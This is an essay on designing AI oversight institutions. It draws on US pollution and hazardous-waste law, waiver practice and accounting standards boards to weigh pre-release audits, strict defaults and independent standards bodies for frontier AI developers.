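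American air pollution law comes close to this. Under a policy that the EPA (2015) traces to December 1987, a company planning a large new source of pollution must first consider the most effective control available. That control becomes the requirement unless the company shows a good reason against it and the permitting authority agrees. Wilson, Martin and Friedland (2011) say the policy is controversial because it places a heavy burden on the applicant, whose objections must be substantial or unique.

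Michigan DEQ's *A Summary of the EPA Instructions For Conducting a BACT Analysis* lists five steps: identify all the controls, eliminate the technically infeasible ones, rank the rest, evaluate the most effective, and choose. Because elimination comes before ranking, an applicant that gets a control classed as infeasible also keeps it out of the comparison. Ranking the controls before eliminating any would record the benefit lost when one is ruled out.

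Officials can also fail to make an applicant meet its burden of proof. In 1999 the operator of the Red Dog zinc mine in Alaska wanted to add a generator. State officials first chose a control that would remove about 90% of the generator's nitrogen oxides, then accepted one that would remove about 30%. They cited the cost to the mine, although the company had refused to supply the financial information they needed to judge it. The EPA blocked the permit, and in 2004 the Supreme Court upheld its power to do so by five votes to four. Without a federal agency able to overrule them, the state officials would have allowed the weaker control because of a cost claim the company had not supported.

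Congress separated the two questions more fully for common pollutants such as ozone. The EPA sets national limits on health grounds alone, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2001 that the agency may not consider cost when setting them. States consider cost when they decide how to comply. Los Angeles still does not meet the ozone limits, but the size of the gap is public. In 2011, though, President Obama told the EPA to withdraw a stricter ozone limit, partly because of the burden on the economy.

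An easier procedure is to publish dissent. In the Seville process, a member who disagrees with a conclusion can have a "split view" recorded if data support it. A later working group can then see which stricter limit someone defended and why. Published reasons can still be unhelpful, because officials may write them mainly to survive a lawsuit, as Love suspected agencies did when replying to comments.

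For AI, any ranking of the options would be uncertain. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model's test results can change with the wording of the questions, and cites a test whose results varied noticeably over ten runs. It proposes a standing group of vetted independent researchers to keep the EU's evaluation standards up to date. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) makes a similar case for a board to keep auditing methods up to date. Either group could rank the options, provided it gave ranges instead of single scores and revised them as the evidence improved.

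### A strict rule if talks fail

When a committee deadlocks, companies usually carry on as before, so those that dislike a measure can gain by delaying it. A strict default reverses this incentive because a demanding rule applies unless the parties agree on something else.

In 1984, Congress wanted companies to treat hazardous waste before burying it, but doubted that the EPA would write treatment standards promptly. It therefore banned burial of each group of wastes from a fixed date unless the EPA had set a standard by then. The final deadline for most wastes was 8 May 1990, and the EPA signed the last large set of standards that day. The agency had covered hundreds of wastes in under six years, less time than OSHA typically took to set one standard. Companies had pressed the EPA to finish because a total ban would have been worse for them than almost any standard.

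The law also let the EPA delay a ban for up to two years if the country lacked treatment capacity, and a single company could get one more year, renewable once, if it had a binding contract to build or obtain capacity. However, the threat of a ban guaranteed only that there would be a rule, not that it would be strict enough. In 1992 a federal appeals court struck down parts of the last set of standards as too weak.

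Waivers can reward the companies that tried least, and they can become routine. When the engine maker Navistar fell behind on a 2010 limit for nitrogen oxides, the EPA let it keep selling truck engines that exceeded the limit if it paid a penalty of about $1,900 per engine. Competitors that had invested in compliance sued because the waiver was costing them sales, and in 2012 a court threw it out because the EPA had skipped public comment. Navistar then adopted the technology its rivals were using.

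Oil refiners had more success. Congress exempted small refineries from the biofuel mandate until 2011 and allowed extensions for hardship. The EPA granted 7 extensions for 2015 and 35 for 2017.

A legislature can also postpone the default, as the EU did with its high-risk AI duties. The default is most likely to survive if some companies have already paid to comply and would lose from a delay.

### A pre-release audit, step by step

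Suppose a legislature is considering several versions of a rule requiring outside audits of the largest developers. Experts with no financial stake first estimate how many of every 100 dangerous releases each version would prevent. The figures below are invented.

| Version | Dangerous releases prevented | Likely objection | Evidence to request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release requires the auditor's approval | 70 | Nobody agrees on what is safe enough | The criteria the company uses to approve its own releases |
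| Auditor runs its own tests before release and publishes a summary | 50 | Too few auditors, too much delay | Auditors approached, fees offered, days per test |
| Auditor confirms before release that promised tests took place | 25 | Cost | Staff hours and invoices |
| Auditor checks once a year that the company follows its framework | 10 | Duplicates internal checks | Results of those checks |

Developers then respond, starting with the top row. Their objection to that row is serious, but a company that decides whether to release a model must already apply some idea of "safe enough". If its criteria are too vague to show an auditor, the legislature learns something important about the company's internal reviews.

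A shortage of auditors can be stated as a number that others can check. If developers release 48 covered models a year and testing each one takes five auditors six weeks, the work comes to 1,440 auditor-weeks, or 32 auditors working 45 weeks a year. If only 20 people are qualified, they can test 30 models. The legislature could begin with the 30 most capable models and extend the rule as more auditors qualify. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators. The body's register would show whether a developer that claimed it could find no auditors had looked for any.

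If the legislature chooses the option in the second row, it publishes an entry for the option in the first. The entry records that the option has been dropped for now because no public standard exists for judging safeguards, that about 20 more dangerous releases in 100 are expected as a result, that two experts dissent, and that a review is due in two years. A trade association that later wants the yearly check instead would have to argue openly for accepting another 40 in 100.

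OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, published in June 2026, sets a lenient default. A government centre would have to evaluate models before release, but it could not block them, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) observes that the requirement would therefore constrain developers only to the extent that the centre had the capacity to evaluate their models.

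Suppose each week of sales is worth $20 million to a developer, and giving testers full access promptly costs it $5 million. Under the lenient default, the developer can save the $5 million by giving access late and still release on schedule. If the release has to wait for the tests, a three-week delay costs $60 million, so prompt access is much cheaper.

Under the strict default, a slow or hostile official could hold up a model that is ready. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, says the Trump administration is already regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria (ARI, 2026). The law would need to state in advance what the auditor tests and how long the tests should take.

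A waiver would cover developers that are not at fault for a late audit. A developer that gave access on time and proved that its auditor was late could release the model to a limited group of customers for 90 days, renewable once, while testing continued. The application would be public so that rivals that had completed their audits could contest it. A developer that had not offered a reasonable fee or adequate access would have to wait. No waiver should cover a model that had already crossed a danger threshold in the company's own tests, since the harm the audit was meant to prevent could occur within 90 days. If most developers applied at once, officials would probably grant nearly all the requests, so the legislature would do better to lower the requirement openly for a fixed period.

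### Two proposals for an AI standards body

Demis Hassabis's plan for an industry-funded body, modelled on FINRA, prompted two counter-proposals that would make the rule-writers more independent. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), published by the Council on Foreign Relations in July, proposes splitting the work into three separately funded parts. Only non-industry money would fund the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". Companies would pay for shared testing tools. Public-interest institutions would carry out the evaluations, perhaps pairing RAND's security expertise with the civil-rights expertise of the Center for Democracy & Technology.

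This plan is strongest on the third party and access. It reserves seats for public-interest organisations and allied governments, and protects funding for assessments of privacy and other rights. Each developer would sign a single multi-year agreement promising both money and access to its models, including unreleased ones, so that it could not quietly withdraw either. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that public members of such boards can acquire conflicts of interest over time, which is another form of the objection to tripartism.

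The plan has no rule for whether a developer may release its model if the specification writers cannot agree or an evaluation runs late. It also doesn't specify who must prove that a specification is infeasible, or where the neutral funding would come from. Nguyen and colleagues advise the body to certify companies' processes and monitoring at first, because the science of measuring models is immature. That is sensible, but it corresponds to the lower rows of the audit table, and without a date for moving to the higher rows, the body could stay there permanently.

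In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) worries that a president could dismiss the head of any new AI regulator, because a Supreme Court decision in June left every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answerable to the White House. Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, prefers an independent board that writes standards and a profession of auditors who check compliance, as in accounting.

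The international accounting board began in 1973 as what Gadinis calls a club of the profession. It changed after the Securities and Exchange Commission refused to recognise its rules, and from 2001 its members worked full-time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of regulators has been able to veto appointments but not standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

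Accounting boards already publish their reasoning and their members' dissents alongside each standard, so they are a good model for that part of the screen. But political pressure can limit a board's independence, as it did in the United States. In 1993 the Financial Accounting Standards Board proposed that companies deduct the cost of employees' stock options from their profits. Companies objected that nobody could value the options reliably and that start-ups would suffer. The Senate voted 88 to 9 to urge the board to drop the idea, and the board retreated, letting companies disclose the cost in a footnote instead. Companies calculated the figure for those footnotes over the next decade, showing that it could be done. After the Enron scandal, the board returned to its original plan and made the deduction compulsory in a 2004 rule.

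The board's members had no ties to the companies, but the companies could lobby Congress, which could take away the board's authority. An AI board would have the same weakness. Requiring developers to publish what a rejected measure would have involved, as the footnotes did, would at least make the measure easier to revive.

Gadinis also argues that AI regulation tends to follow what companies already do, and says the EU's AI Act copied their internal systems almost intact. A board that starts from existing practice would quickly have a workable first standard but would miss measures no developer has tried. ARI would instead hold every covered developer's published framework to minimum federal standards. Those standards could include untried measures if the officials writing them were willing to go beyond current practice.

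The accounting history suggests one way states could influence the body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. The companies want its standards to count, and states that require audits can decide whether to recognise them. California and Illinois could refuse recognition until the people who write the standards no longer work for the developers or depend on them for pay.
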